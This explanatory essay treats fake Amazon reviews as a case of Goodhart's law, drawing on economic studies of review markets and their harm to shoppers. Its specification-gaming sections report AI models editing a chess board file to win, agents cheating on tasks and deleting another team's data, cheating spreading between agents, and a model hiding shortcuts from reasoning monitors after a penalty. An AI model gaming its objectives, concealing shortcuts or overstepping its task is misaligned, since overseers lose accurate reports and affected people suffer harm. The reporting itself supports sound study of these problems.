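# Fake reviews on Amazon as a case of Goodhart's law

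## How the star rating became a target

Amazon shows a star rating from one to five beside its products, computed from the ratings customers leave. The rating is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the product's quality. Shoppers rely on it heavily when they cannot examine a product before paying for it. Higher ratings also bring sellers more sales, so a trade in fake reviews has grown up. A review is fake if the reviewer does not exist, misrepresents their experience, or is paid by the seller on condition that the review is positive. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people act to raise it.

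### What the rating does on Amazon

Shoppers read reviews, and Amazon's search algorithm also uses them to decide which products to list first. *Can You Trust a Product Review on Amazon*, an article by the online retail research firm Marketplace Pulse, linked this to Goodhart's law about a year after Amazon's 2016 ban on reviews written in exchange for free products. It argued that gaming the reviews is unusually lucrative because they serve both purposes. On an ordinary shop's website, reviews have much less effect on which products customers see.

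Reviews matter most for unknown brands. For years the independent businesses that sell through Amazon mostly resold established brands. Then many of them launched their own, often by putting their name on a factory's existing goods. Such a product arrives with no reputation, and Marketplace Pulse observes that shoppers will not risk buying it even at a great price. It needs reviews to get sales, but it also needs sales to get reviews. Organic reviews, meaning those from customers whom the seller has not paid or rewarded, come slowly for dull goods, because far fewer people want to rate a $19.95 coat rack than the new Star Wars film.

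Amazon says on its product pages that the star rating is not a simple average. The calculation considers how recent a review is and whether the reviewer bought the item on Amazon, and the company also analyzes reviews for trustworthiness. Amazon does not publish the weights, but a simple average is enough to show the incentive to buy reviews. If a product has 45 reviews averaging 4.1 stars, buying 20 five-star reviews raises the average to about 4.4. The seller pays little more than the cost of refunding 20 purchases.

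In general, adding k five-star reviews to a product with n reviews averaging r stars raises the average by k(5 − r)/(n + k). The gain shrinks as n grows. With 450 reviews instead of 45, the same twenty five-star reviews would lift the product only from 4.10 to 4.14, so fake reviews help new products most. They also help bad products more than good ones. With 45 existing reviews, those twenty would raise a 3.5-star average by nearly half a star, but a 4.1-star average by less than three tenths. Amazon's real formula may reduce these gains, though perhaps not by much, because a paid reviewer who actually orders the product leaves a review that is both recent and attached to a purchase, and so does well on the two factors Amazon names.

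### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) explains that central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting quantities with a stable relationship to it, and that in most cases the relationship then broke down. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the best-known version of Goodhart's law in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

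Strathern's sentence is catchier and more absolute, but Goodhart's fits Amazon better because it concerns a regularity and someone who relies on it to control something else. On Amazon, well-rated products were mostly good products, and the company relies on that regularity when it uses reviews to rank search results. Neither wording explains why the regularity breaks down.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms of Goodhart's law in 2018: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems in the theory of AI agents, explains all four. Each has a counterpart in product ratings.

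Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Among a hundred phone chargers of similar quality with ten reviews each, the top-rated one probably got lucky with its reviewers, and its score will fall as more reviews come in. The standard correction is to discount a measure for its expected noise. Shoppers do this informally when they prefer 4.6 stars from two thousand buyers to 5.0 stars from three.

In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but stops tracking it at extreme values. A maker whose product rises from three stars to four has most likely fixed something, but one trying to get from 4.7 to 4.9 may have no faults left to fix and may raise the rating with prettier packaging instead.

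Causal Goodhart occurs when someone tries to reach a goal by changing a measure that is correlated with it but does not cause it. Good products earn good ratings, but raising a rating does not make the product better. A seller can raise it by asking for reviews the day after delivery, when buyers are pleased and nothing has had time to break. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

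Bought reviews are a case of adversarial Goodhart, in which agents with their own goals manipulate the measure. They also fit causal Goodhart, since paying for stars does not improve a lamp, but that category leaves out the deliberate manipulation that makes them so hard to deal with. The seller knows roughly how the measure works, wants the sale rather than an accurate score, and pays for reviews that look organic. The resulting error does not average out as reviews accumulate, and discounting small samples does not remove it, because the seller can buy more reviews. If Amazon changes the formula, sellers can change what they buy. Marketplace Pulse also describes brands that post fake negative reviews on competitors' products, which then sink in the search results.

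Demski and Garrabrant write that the four mechanisms tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, with the adversarial one last, partly because manipulators have no reason to start before the measure matters. This matches Marketplace Pulse's account of Amazon, where the incentive to fake reviews grew as more sellers came to depend on reviews. Marketplace Pulse expected that customers would eventually stop trusting reviews, and that a new metric would replace them and be manipulated too. Purchase counts, the obvious candidate, are even easier to fake for sellers who can afford to buy their own stock.

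### When a higher score means a worse product

A measure can fail by becoming uninformative, or it can fail by pointing the wrong way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when each happens, using a very simple model:

M = G + ξ

In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. On Amazon, M would be the displayed rating, G the rating the product deserves, and ξ everything else that affects the displayed rating, including luck and bribery. They assume that ξ is independent of G, then ask what happens to G as selection on M becomes stricter, such as keeping the top 10% of items and then the top 1%.

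Whether stricter selection helps depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow normal distributions, large errors are so rare that stricter selection keeps finding better items, although the correlation between measure and goal among the selected items falls extremely slowly towards zero. If the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, which has a thicker tail, and the goal has a ceiling, selection helps only up to a point. Beyond that point a higher score no longer indicates a better item, but selecting for it does no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak Goodhart's law.

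The strong law appears when the discrepancy follows a power law, under which enormous errors are uncommon but not extremely rare. As selection gets stricter, the average quality of the selected items first rises, then falls back to what it would be with no selection. This happens because a poor item needs a bigger error than a good one to clear a high bar. Under a power law, errors above a large threshold exceed it by an average amount proportional to the threshold. The poor items that clear the bar therefore tend to clear it by more, and end up above the good ones.

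The paper gives a strict rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, which most people would consider excellent, selecting anything narrower than the top 49% can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

Star ratings stop at five, so their errors cannot strictly follow a power law, but a few large errors among many small ones are enough to cause the same reversal. Suppose that good lamps deserve 4.3 stars and poor ones 3.5, and that luck shifts any rating by at most 0.2. A shopper who insists on at least 4.4 stars gets only good lamps. Now suppose that the sellers of one in ten poor lamps buy enough fake reviews to add a star. On a plain average, a lamp with twenty organic reviews would need forty five-star ones. The boosted lamps now reach as high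 as 4.7 stars, while the good lamps reach only 4.5. A shopper who insists on more than 4.5 stars therefore gets only poor lamps, and would do better with a lower cutoff.

The assumption that discrepancy and goal are independent looks doubtful for bought reviews, because each bought review raises a bad product's average more than a good one's. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and examines a case in which large discrepancies go together with low values of the goal. In that case, increasingly strict selection on the measure drives the goal to its minimum. The paper leaves malicious players to future work. A seller who deliberately chooses the size of the discrepancy presumably makes the outcome worse than either model predicts.

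### Specification gaming

Training an AI system usually means adjusting it until it scores well on a numerical objective. Thomas and Uminsky point out that this makes a measure the target by definition. They cite the markets for fake reviews as one example of people gaming an algorithm. An AI system can also game its stated objective by scoring well in a way its designers did not intend, which is usually called specification gaming or reward hacking.

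*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an example of this from an experiment by Palisade Research. The researchers told OpenAI's model o3 to win a game of chess against Stockfish, an engine it cannot beat. The model won no games by normal play, but in 88% of its runs it hacked the environment by editing the file that stored the board. An edited board does produce a win, which is all the instruction required. The instruction left out that the win should come from playing chess, because any human player would take that for granted.

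Earlier research had looked at less flagrant failures. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use a reward model's score as a proxy for human judgment when they train a language model. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its preference labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by "best-of-n" sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

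As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original behavior, α reflects the early gains and β reflects the damage that builds up later. The gold score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training data also led to better gold scores.

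Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy trained on examples where longer answers won may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. They did not expect their results to capture adversarial Goodhart, because the models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies", and they warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became powerful enough.

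That was in 2022. Current models are powerful enough, and how often they cheat varies widely. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The worst results were 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 reported in *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

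Only some of this is manipulation of a measure in the strict sense. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that counts tampering with the scorer, but also crossing boundaries and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The margins of error are also wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is meaningful.

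Cheating can also spread from one AI agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six frontier models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated afterward.

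## The 2016 ban on reviews written for free products

Amazon prohibited payment for reviews, but until October 2016 it let sellers offer free or discounted products in return for them, as long as the reviewer disclosed the arrangement. According to CTV News' *Amazon star ratings distorted by incentivized reviews*, reviewers usually wrote that they had received the product free or at a discount "in exchange for my honest, unbiased review".

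These incentivized reviews gave new products a start, but they also let sellers choose their reviewers. Park, Shin and Xie (2023) interviewed active reviewers for *Disclosure in Incentivized Reviews* and learned that sellers approached people whose past reviews had been positive and informative. Many reviewers wrote hundreds of reviews, and some were semi-professionals who stayed positive so that sellers would keep working with them, according to the University of Florida's *Incentivized online reviews inflate product ratings, sales, even when disclosed*. Park also met reviewers who consistently gave five stars and believed they were being honest. They may well have been, and a seller can get a high rating from honest reviewers by choosing enough people who like everything.

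In September 2016 the research group ReviewMeta published a comparison of about seven million Amazon reviews. Reviews that disclosed an incentive averaged 4.74 stars, and those that didn't averaged 4.36. Amazon's ratings are bunched so closely together that this difference would move a product from the 54th percentile to the 94th, as EcommerceBytes' *Compensated Amazon Reviewers Can’t Help Bias* (2016) reported. Incentivized reviewers were also 12 times less likely to give one star.

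A product's average would rise by that full amount only if all its reviews were incentivized. If half were, it would average 4.55. ReviewMeta's averages also come from different mixes of products, so some of the gap could exist because the products sellers gave away were better.

### What Amazon banned and what it kept

Amazon banned the practice on October 3, 2016, less than two weeks after ReviewMeta released a video about its findings. The video had drawn more than 500,000 views, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon bans incentivized reviews after report proves they’re biased* (2016). The new guidelines prohibited posting content in exchange for "compensation of any kind", including free and discounted products.

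Amazon's *Update on customer reviews* set out two exceptions. Publishers could still send advance copies of books, and Amazon kept its own Vine program. In Vine, suppliers provide the free products but Amazon invites the reviewers, who pick one or two items a month and remain anonymous to the supplier. They do not have to write a review, and Amazon limits how many Vine reviews it displays for each product.

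*Top 5 Questions About Amazon’s Ban on Incentivized Reviews* (Klugerman, 2016) pointed out that Vine at the time accepted only vendors who supplied Amazon's own retail business. Independent sellers with unknown brands, who most needed early reviews, therefore lost the only incentive they had been allowed to offer for them and got no substitute.

Amazon said that incentivized reviews were only a "tiny fraction" of the total, which was probably true. *Do Incentivized Reviews Poison the Well?*, a 2022 analysis by Park, Aziz and Lee, found disclosures in 7,082 of 2.37 million reviews from the eight weeks before the ban, or 0.3%. But incentivized reviews were heavily concentrated on certain products. Park, Shin and Xie collected every review of 5,273 products that had at least one incentivized review from a leading reviewer, and 37% of the reviews they collected carried a disclosure. The ratings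 of these products would have depended a good deal on free samples.

### Whether disclosure protected shoppers

Disclosure might protect shoppers by making reviewers more careful to be fair, or by leading shoppers to give reviews less weight. Park, Shin and Xie tested both possibilities.

For the first test they used 654,463 reviews collected just before the ban. They compared disclosed incentivized reviews with reviews labeled "verified purchase", which means the reviewer bought the product on Amazon. The incentivized reviews averaged 4.73 stars and the verified ones 4.08. The gap was 0.48 stars when they compared reviews of the same product and controlled for the reviewer's ranking and experience and the review's date. These controls address the main weakness of ReviewMeta's comparison. If anything, the estimate is too low, because some verified reviewers may have taken payment without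 disclosing it.

They also looked at 620 of Amazon's top reviewers who had written both incentivized and non-incentivized reviews. The same person rated products 0.17 stars higher when the review was incentivized. The samples differ, so one cannot simply subtract 0.17 from 0.48, but the smaller figure suggests that much of the inflation came from sellers' choice of reviewers.

The inflation was worst for bad products. Park, Shin and Xie had independent quality scores from the magazine Consumer Reports for 105 appliances and electronic products. Their estimates imply that a disclosed review added about 0.49 stars for a product at the bottom of its category and about 0.12 for one at the top, presumably in part because the five-star ceiling leaves less room to inflate a good product's rating. When the worst products have the largest errors, a shopper's insistence on a high rating can backfire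 badly, as in the case Majka and El-Mhamdi examined.

In a second test, Park, Shin and Xie examined whether the inflation misled shoppers. Amazon deleted the old incentivized reviews gradually, and 35% of those in the sample were still on the site in March 2017, so the researchers could compare products that had lost some or all of their incentivized reviews with products that had not yet lost any. They tracked both groups from April 2016 to March 2017 and measured how much more the first group's sales changed after the ban. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between products and any trend that the two groups share.

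Amazon does not publish sales figures, so the study used sales rank, in which a lower number means more sales. The rank numbers of products that lost incentivized reviews rose by an estimated 9.1% relative to the others (an effect of 0.087 on the logarithm of sales rank), meaning that these products sold less. If shoppers had already been fully discounting these reviews, deleting them should have made little difference.

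Lower star ratings probably don't explain the whole drop in sales, because the affected products also had fewer reviews. To separate the two effects, the researchers divided these products by how far their average rating had dropped. The rank number rose by about 8% for products with smaller drops and about 12% for those with larger ones, a statistically significant difference. So the inflated ratings did raise sales, though the number of reviews may have mattered too.

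The extra sales seem to have included products that disappointed shoppers, not just good products they might otherwise have missed. After the deletions, the affected products received about 4% fewer one-star reviews from verified buyers than expected from the comparison group, and a decline remained after the researchers controlled for sales.

Amazon did not choose at random which reviews to delete first, since products with more incentivized reviews were more likely to lose some. To check whether this affected their results, Park, Shin and Xie compared the same products on Amazon's American and British sites during the seven weeks before the British site adopted the ban on November 22, 2016. The American sales rank numbers rose by about 26% relative to the British ones, and one-star reviews fell by about 7%. The 95% interval for the sales rank estimate runs from roughly 5% to 51%, so the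 direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

Across 432 products, Vine reviews averaged 0.035 stars lower than verified reviews of the same product, which was not a statistically significant difference. They were also no more generous to low-quality products. Vine reviewers get free products too, so the free product alone cannot explain the inflation. Park, Shin and Xie attribute it to who provides the reward. A seller benefits from a high rating for its own product, while Amazon sells competing products and gains little from inflating any one of them. But the result comes from appliances and electronics that Consumer Reports had tested, so it might not apply to the obscure brands that relied most on free samples.

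### What happened to organic reviews

The ban could also have changed reviews written without an incentive. A second team, led by Jaecheol Park of the University of British Columbia, has studied this in several versions of a working paper. In the latest version, *Platform Intervention and Ecosystem Response*, Park, Wu and colleagues used a language model to find incentive disclosures in 15.3 million reviews. They compared products affected by the ban with similar products, again using difference-in-differences.

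The paper describes two ways incentivized reviews might affect organic ones. Customers might not bother to add a review if the page already has plenty of information, an effect the paper calls crowd-out. Or they might take the disclosures as a sign of salesmanship and become more skeptical.

After the ban, the affected products received 5% more organic reviews a week than they otherwise would have, and these reviews were 9% longer. Images and readers' "helpful" votes also increased, but ratings and the positivity of the text did not change. Park, Wu and colleagues conclude that crowd-out was the main effect, though skepticism mattered more where readers were paying closer attention. An online randomized experiment supported the psychological assumptions behind both effects.

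A 5% increase is a small benefit for a new product that has just lost its free-sample reviews. In the 2022 version, the affected products averaged about two organic reviews a week, so they would have gained roughly one extra review every ten weeks.

The findings have also shifted between versions. In 2022, Park, Aziz and Lee reported that the ban made organic reviews shorter and more negative, with fewer images. In their 2024 revision, they found that these reviews became longer and more positive, with more images. In the latest version, they again found longer reviews with more images, but no change in tone. The team changed its statistical methods between versions, and the samples also differ. Only the increases in the number and helpfulness of organic reviews appear in all three versions, so these findings deserve the most confidence, and claims about tone deserve rather little.

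### Whether payment moved out of sight

On the day of the ban, The Next Web's *Amazon finally kills the review scheme responsible for millions of shady ratings* (2016) predicted that sellers would almost certainly find loopholes. About a year later, Marketplace Pulse argued that the ban had only led sellers to hide their payments for reviews.

Hidden payment certainly existed after the ban, most visibly in Facebook groups that matched sellers with reviewers, and it was still common years later. In August 2023 the British consumer organization Which? surveyed 1,556 people for *One in 10 Amazon customers offered ‘bribes’ for positive reviews*. Of those who had bought from Amazon in the previous year, 10% had found a card in the packaging that offered an incentive for a five-star review. This is worse than the old exchange of free products for reviews, because the reward explicitly depends on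 the rating and the seller has no reason to want it disclosed.

This evidence does not establish that the ban caused the hidden payments. Some sellers may have been paying secretly before the ban, since an undisclosed five-star review was always more persuasive than one with a disclaimer. Showing that payments shifted from open to hidden would require knowing how much was already hidden before October 2016, and neither Marketplace Pulse's account of the market nor a 2023 survey can provide that baseline.

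Park, Wu and colleagues examined what sellers did after the ban and concluded that a shift to undisclosed incentives does not explain their results. They needed to check this because their language model identifies incentivized reviews by their disclosures, so a secretly paid review would be counted as organic. The unchanged ratings fit their conclusion, since many hidden five-star reviews should have raised the average. But their conclusion concerns the extra organic reviews and does not rule out growth in hidden payment elsewhere. A before-and-after comparison also needs products that were on sale before the ban, so it cannot include a brand that launched in 2017 and paid secretly from the start.

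Marketplace Pulse was right that payment for reviews continued after the ban, but the ban also helped buyers. Deleting the disclosed reviews reduced sales of products with inflated ratings and left fewer buyers disappointed, at least in the first six months. It is unknown how much of that gain was lost when sellers later paid for reviews in secret.

One clear drawback of the ban was that it made incentivized reviews harder for outsiders to measure. ReviewMeta and both academic teams had found them by searching for the disclaimer, which did little for shoppers. Reviews written for hidden payments contain no such phrase.

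### A penalty on written reasoning

Google lost visibility in a similar way during an AI training run. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached this written reasoning. According to Google's account, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, the run was small and not part of any production model. Language about hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks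 about as often as before.

In both cases, acknowledgment became rarer while the behavior continued, so anyone who relied on acknowledgments would have underestimated the problem. But Amazon banned the payments themselves and deleted the resulting reviews, whereas Google's penalty accidentally discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts. Google could also inspect the solutions and count the unmentioned shortcuts, but nobody outside the trade can count secretly paid reviews. Sellers hide payments deliberately, to avoid punishment, while training can make penalized wording rarer whether or not the model is trying to conceal anything.

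## The Facebook market for five-star reviews

Around 2020, many sellers who secretly paid for Amazon reviews found reviewers in private Facebook groups. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into these groups to record which products sellers wanted reviewed, then tracked those products on Amazon. They therefore knew which sellers were buying fake reviews without having to guess from the reviews.

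A transaction starts when the seller posts a photo of the product with a phrase such as "need reviews" or "refund after pp" ("pp" means PayPal). An interested member replies by private message. To avoid detection by Amazon, the seller sends search terms instead of a link, and the reviewer finds the product as an ordinary shopper would. The reviewer pays the full price, so the review gets a verified purchase label. Sellers usually ask reviewers to wait ten days before posting and encourage long reviews with photos or video, but in many cases the reviewer has never opened the box. Once the five-star review is up, the seller refunds the price through PayPal, usually along with the sales tax and PayPal's fee. About 15% of the products also came with a cash bonus, which averaged $6.24.

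Anyone could find the groups by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". Between late March and early October 2020, about 23 groups were active on a typical day, and each averaged 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day. The totals are smaller than these averages suggest because the same people joined several groups. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but they soon reappeared. Amazon later sued administrators of such groups.

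The assistants identified about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. The products averaged 4.4 stars when the assistants first saw them, compared with 4.2 for other products in the same search results, though earlier campaigns may already have raised their ratings. The median product had 45 reviews and had been on sale for five months. Almost none belonged to a well-known brand.

### What a fake review costs

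The refund looks like the price of a fake review, but most of that money comes back to the seller, because the reviewer has just bought the seller's product. What the seller loses is the cost of making the product, plus whatever goes to Amazon, PayPal and the tax authorities:

Cost = MC + P(τ + f + c) + K

Here P is the product's price, MC the cost of making one unit, τ the sales tax rate, f PayPal's fee, c Amazon's commission and K any cash bonus. An ordinary sale earns the seller P(1 − c) − MC. Dividing the cost of a review by this profit gives the number of extra sales at which the review pays for itself. If there is no bonus, and λ is the seller's margin, (P − MC)/P, the price cancels out:

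Q = (1 − λ + τ + f + c) / (λ − c)

He and colleagues put sales tax at 6.56% and PayPal's fee at 2.9%. Amazon's commission is nearly always 8% or 15%, depending on the category. At 8%, the formula becomes Q = (1.175 − λ)/(λ − 0.08). The paper applies it to two $25 products, one costing $15 to make and the other $20. The last row below repeats the calculation at 15%.

| | Costs $15 to make | Costs $20 to make |
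|---|---|---|
| Tax and fees on one fake review | $4.37 | $4.37 |
| Total cost of one fake review | $19.37 | $24.37 |
| Profit on one ordinary sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Extra sales needed to break even | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| The same at a 15% commission | 3.4 | 20.9 |

The product that is cheaper to make costs less to give away and earns more on each sale. The higher profit matters more, because it is almost three times as large, while the review is only a fifth cheaper. At a margin of about 63%, one extra sale covers the cost of the review, and He and colleagues write that cheap Chinese imports often have margins around that level.

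If the $15 product is also the worse one, adversarial Goodhart is especially damaging here, because the sellers with the strongest reason to inflate their ratings have the products that least deserve high ratings. But this assumes that the two products sell at the same price and that a fake review brings each the same number of extra sales. The formula also leaves out the risk of punishment.

The same arithmetic makes attacks on competitors unattractive. A verified one-star review of a rival's $25 product would cost the attacker about $27.40, because the rival keeps the proceeds of the sale, and the customers it drives away may go to a third seller. Marketplace Pulse reported such attacks, but on Amazon they should be much rarer than self-promotion.

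### What the reviews did for sales

After a product's first Facebook post, its weekly number of new reviews nearly doubled, and the average of those reviews rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5 at its peak. The higher ratings faded within two to four weeks. The product's position in Amazon's search results also improved, with little reversal even two months after the campaign ended. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20.

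Fake reviews may not account for all of the rise in sales, because many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time. Sellers also tended to start buying reviews when their sales were falling, which would hide some of the reviews' effect.

Amazon accidentally created a better test in mid-March 2020, when it suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers presumably did not expect this, so those who had just started buying reviews got almost nothing for their money. He and colleagues compared 74 such products with 1,307 whose sellers had started buying at other times. Both groups had sellers who wanted fake reviews, and their prices and advertising changed in similar ways, but only the larger group's review counts grew much.

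The sales rank numbers of the unlucky products rose by about 22% after their first post, meaning their sales kept falling. The lucky products' numbers fell by about 16%. He et al. give 16% as the overall effect of fake reviews, but this seems too low. If the unlucky products show what would have happened without fake reviews, the reviews lowered the rank number by about 31%.

Seventy-four products is a small group, and they were older than the others and had about twice as many reviews. Mid-March 2020 was also when the pandemic disrupted American shopping. The researchers matched the two groups on the characteristics that differed and adjusted for changes that affected all products in a given week. They also repeated the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier, and again as if it had happened four weeks later, and found no difference between the groups either time. The later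 date fell in April, well into the pandemic, so the pandemic alone probably does not explain the result.

### Whether good sellers buy the most

Shoppers are not necessarily worse off when sellers who buy reviews sell more. In a 2006 model, the economist Chrysanthos Dellarocas showed that the sellers with the best products might buy the most fake reviews, which would make ratings more informative. This happens if a boost in rating adds more sales for a product that is already well rated. That is plausible on Amazon, where ratings affect a product's place in the search results. Fake reviews would then work like advertising, and could help good new products that nobody has reviewed yet.

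*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a shorter article by the same three researchers, reports that these products' average weekly rating fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 within eight weeks after the sellers stopped paying for reviews. This was lower than when the campaigns began, and sales dropped too. If Dellarocas's account described this market, customers should have kept giving the products high ratings. The share of one-star reviews rose most for products that had been listed for less than 60 days when their sellers started buying reviews, although the advertising defense should have worked best for these products. Two months after the campaigns, more than 20% of their new reviews gave one star.

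Some of those one-star reviews may reflect annoyance more than poor quality, since a buyer who expected a 4.5-star product may rate a merely decent one harshly. According to He and colleagues, such a buyer has still lost out, by overpaying or missing a better alternative. The wording also points to real defects. Terms such as "broke", "stop work" and "waste money" distinguished one-star reviews written after a campaign from earlier ones, which were more often about quirks of the particular product.

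Amazon caught many of the fake reviews, but late. It eventually deleted 43% of these products' reviews, after an average delay of more than 100 days and a median of 53, whereas half of the campaigns lasted six days or less. The deletions appear well targeted, since the vast majority were of five-star reviews. Verified purchase labels didn't help distinguish the deleted reviews, since 98% of them had one, as did 96% of those that stayed up.

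Products also kept their improved search positions after Amazon deleted their fake reviews. Sherry He and colleagues suggest that Amazon could push products down the search results when it deletes the reviews, which might make a profitable practice very unprofitable.

### How much shoppers lose

Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, measured the harm in an experiment in which about 10,000 people in the UK chose among five equally priced products on a site resembling Amazon. Fake reviews made participants more likely to choose a poor product, and fake written reviews raised that likelihood by seven percentage points, according to Axios' *Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says* (2022). Akesson and colleagues put the loss at about 12 cents per dollar spent. People who distrusted reviews were less affected, and teaching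 participants about fake reviews reduced the loss by 44%.

The 12 cents apply to that experiment, with its fixed prices and small choice of products. On Amazon, sellers also respond to one another's ratings and prices. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, built a model of the market that includes these responses, using the products from the Facebook groups. It separates two kinds of harm. Misinformation leads shoppers to overrate products with fake reviews, while mistrust leads them to discount all ratings, including honest ones. In simplified form, a wary shopper's estimate of quality is:

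E(q | R) = p · E(q | R, fake) + (1 − p) · R

Suppose a product is rated 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shopper thinks there is a 40% chance that the rating is manipulated, and that manipulated products with that rating have a true quality of 0.6. The shopper would then estimate the product's quality at 0.78, which is too low if the rating is honest and too high if it is manipulated.

Mistrust would do less damage if shoppers could tell which products had bought fake reviews, but they are very bad at this. The December 2024 draft of *Misinformation and Mistrust* describes a survey in which 401 Amazon shoppers looked at product pages and estimated the probability that each product had bought fake reviews. The average answer was 42% for products that had and 39% for products that hadn't. Another 100 people could also read a sample of the reviews. Most did, and they gave almost identical answers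 for the two groups of products (35.2% and 34.8%).

The survey paid x cents for an answer of x% if the product had bought reviews, and 100 − x cents if it hadn't. Respondents trying to maximize their earnings should therefore have answered either 0 or 100, so the average answers may not measure their beliefs well. But the rule still rewarded respondents for distinguishing products that had bought reviews from those that hadn't, and they could barely do so.

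Reading the text helps so little because paid reviewers have a strong financial incentive to sound authentic, as Hollenbeck told Nautilus in *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*. Looking at who wrote the reviews works better, because a seller can tell a reviewer what to write but has little control over what else that person reviews. Sellers in the Facebook groups draw on the same limited pool of people, so their products share unusually many reviewers. In *Detecting Fake Review Buyers Using Network Structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on this pattern and other features. *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews* (Gandhi and Hollenbeck, 2023) reports that it classified about 86% of products correctly.

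UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports that in the 2025 version of the market model, products with fake reviews sell 27.2% more units than they would if no product had fake reviews, even though their sellers raise prices. Honest sellers sell 4.4% fewer units and cut their prices. Shoppers benefit from those cuts but lose more by choosing worse products. Most of the loss comes from misinformation. Mistrust also causes mistakes, but when shoppers pay less attention to ratings, sellers have to compete harder on price, which largely offsets the harm from mistrust.

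### Amazon's incentive to act

Amazon takes a percentage of each sale, so fake reviews raise its revenue when they lead shoppers to overrate products and buy more. They also create mistrust, which lowers revenue. Gandhi and colleagues conclude in the 2025 version of their paper that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, but in the 2024 draft they had reported that Amazon earned slightly more with fake reviews than without them. The overall effect on revenue is therefore probably small, and its direction depends on details of the model.

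Neither version gives Amazon a strong financial reason to act. Amazon mainly removes fake reviews quietly, which is the policy that costs it most in the short run. It loses the extra sales from those reviews without making shoppers less suspicious. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the most lucrative strategy would be to convince the public that policing is strict while removing only enough fake reviews to be believed. Amazon does seem to care about more than short-run revenue, since it said it spent over $500 million fighting fraud and abuse in 2019.

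### Whether the rating collapsed

The star rating had become nearly useless to shoppers comparing a review buyer with its closest competitors. In the data behind Gandhi and colleagues' 2024 draft, the buyers displayed an average of 4.34 stars and the competitors 4.31. The researchers estimate that the buyers' ratings would have been about 0.7 stars lower without fake reviews.

Sellers had bought reviews for 19% of the products in these data, but the share across Amazon was presumably lower, because the researchers had sought out review buyers and their competitors. The data therefore do not show that ratings had become useless across the site. A shopper choosing between two honest products could still learn something from their ratings. Organic reviews also counteracted the fake ones, as the one-star reviews after each campaign show, but too late to help the people who wrote them.

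The trade in fake reviews is evidence that shoppers still relied on the stars. If they had stopped, fake reviews would have brought no extra sales and sellers would have had no reason to pay for them. So fake reviews made the ratings less informative, severely for some products, but the ratings remained informative enough for sellers to gain from manipulating them.

### What AI-written reviews change

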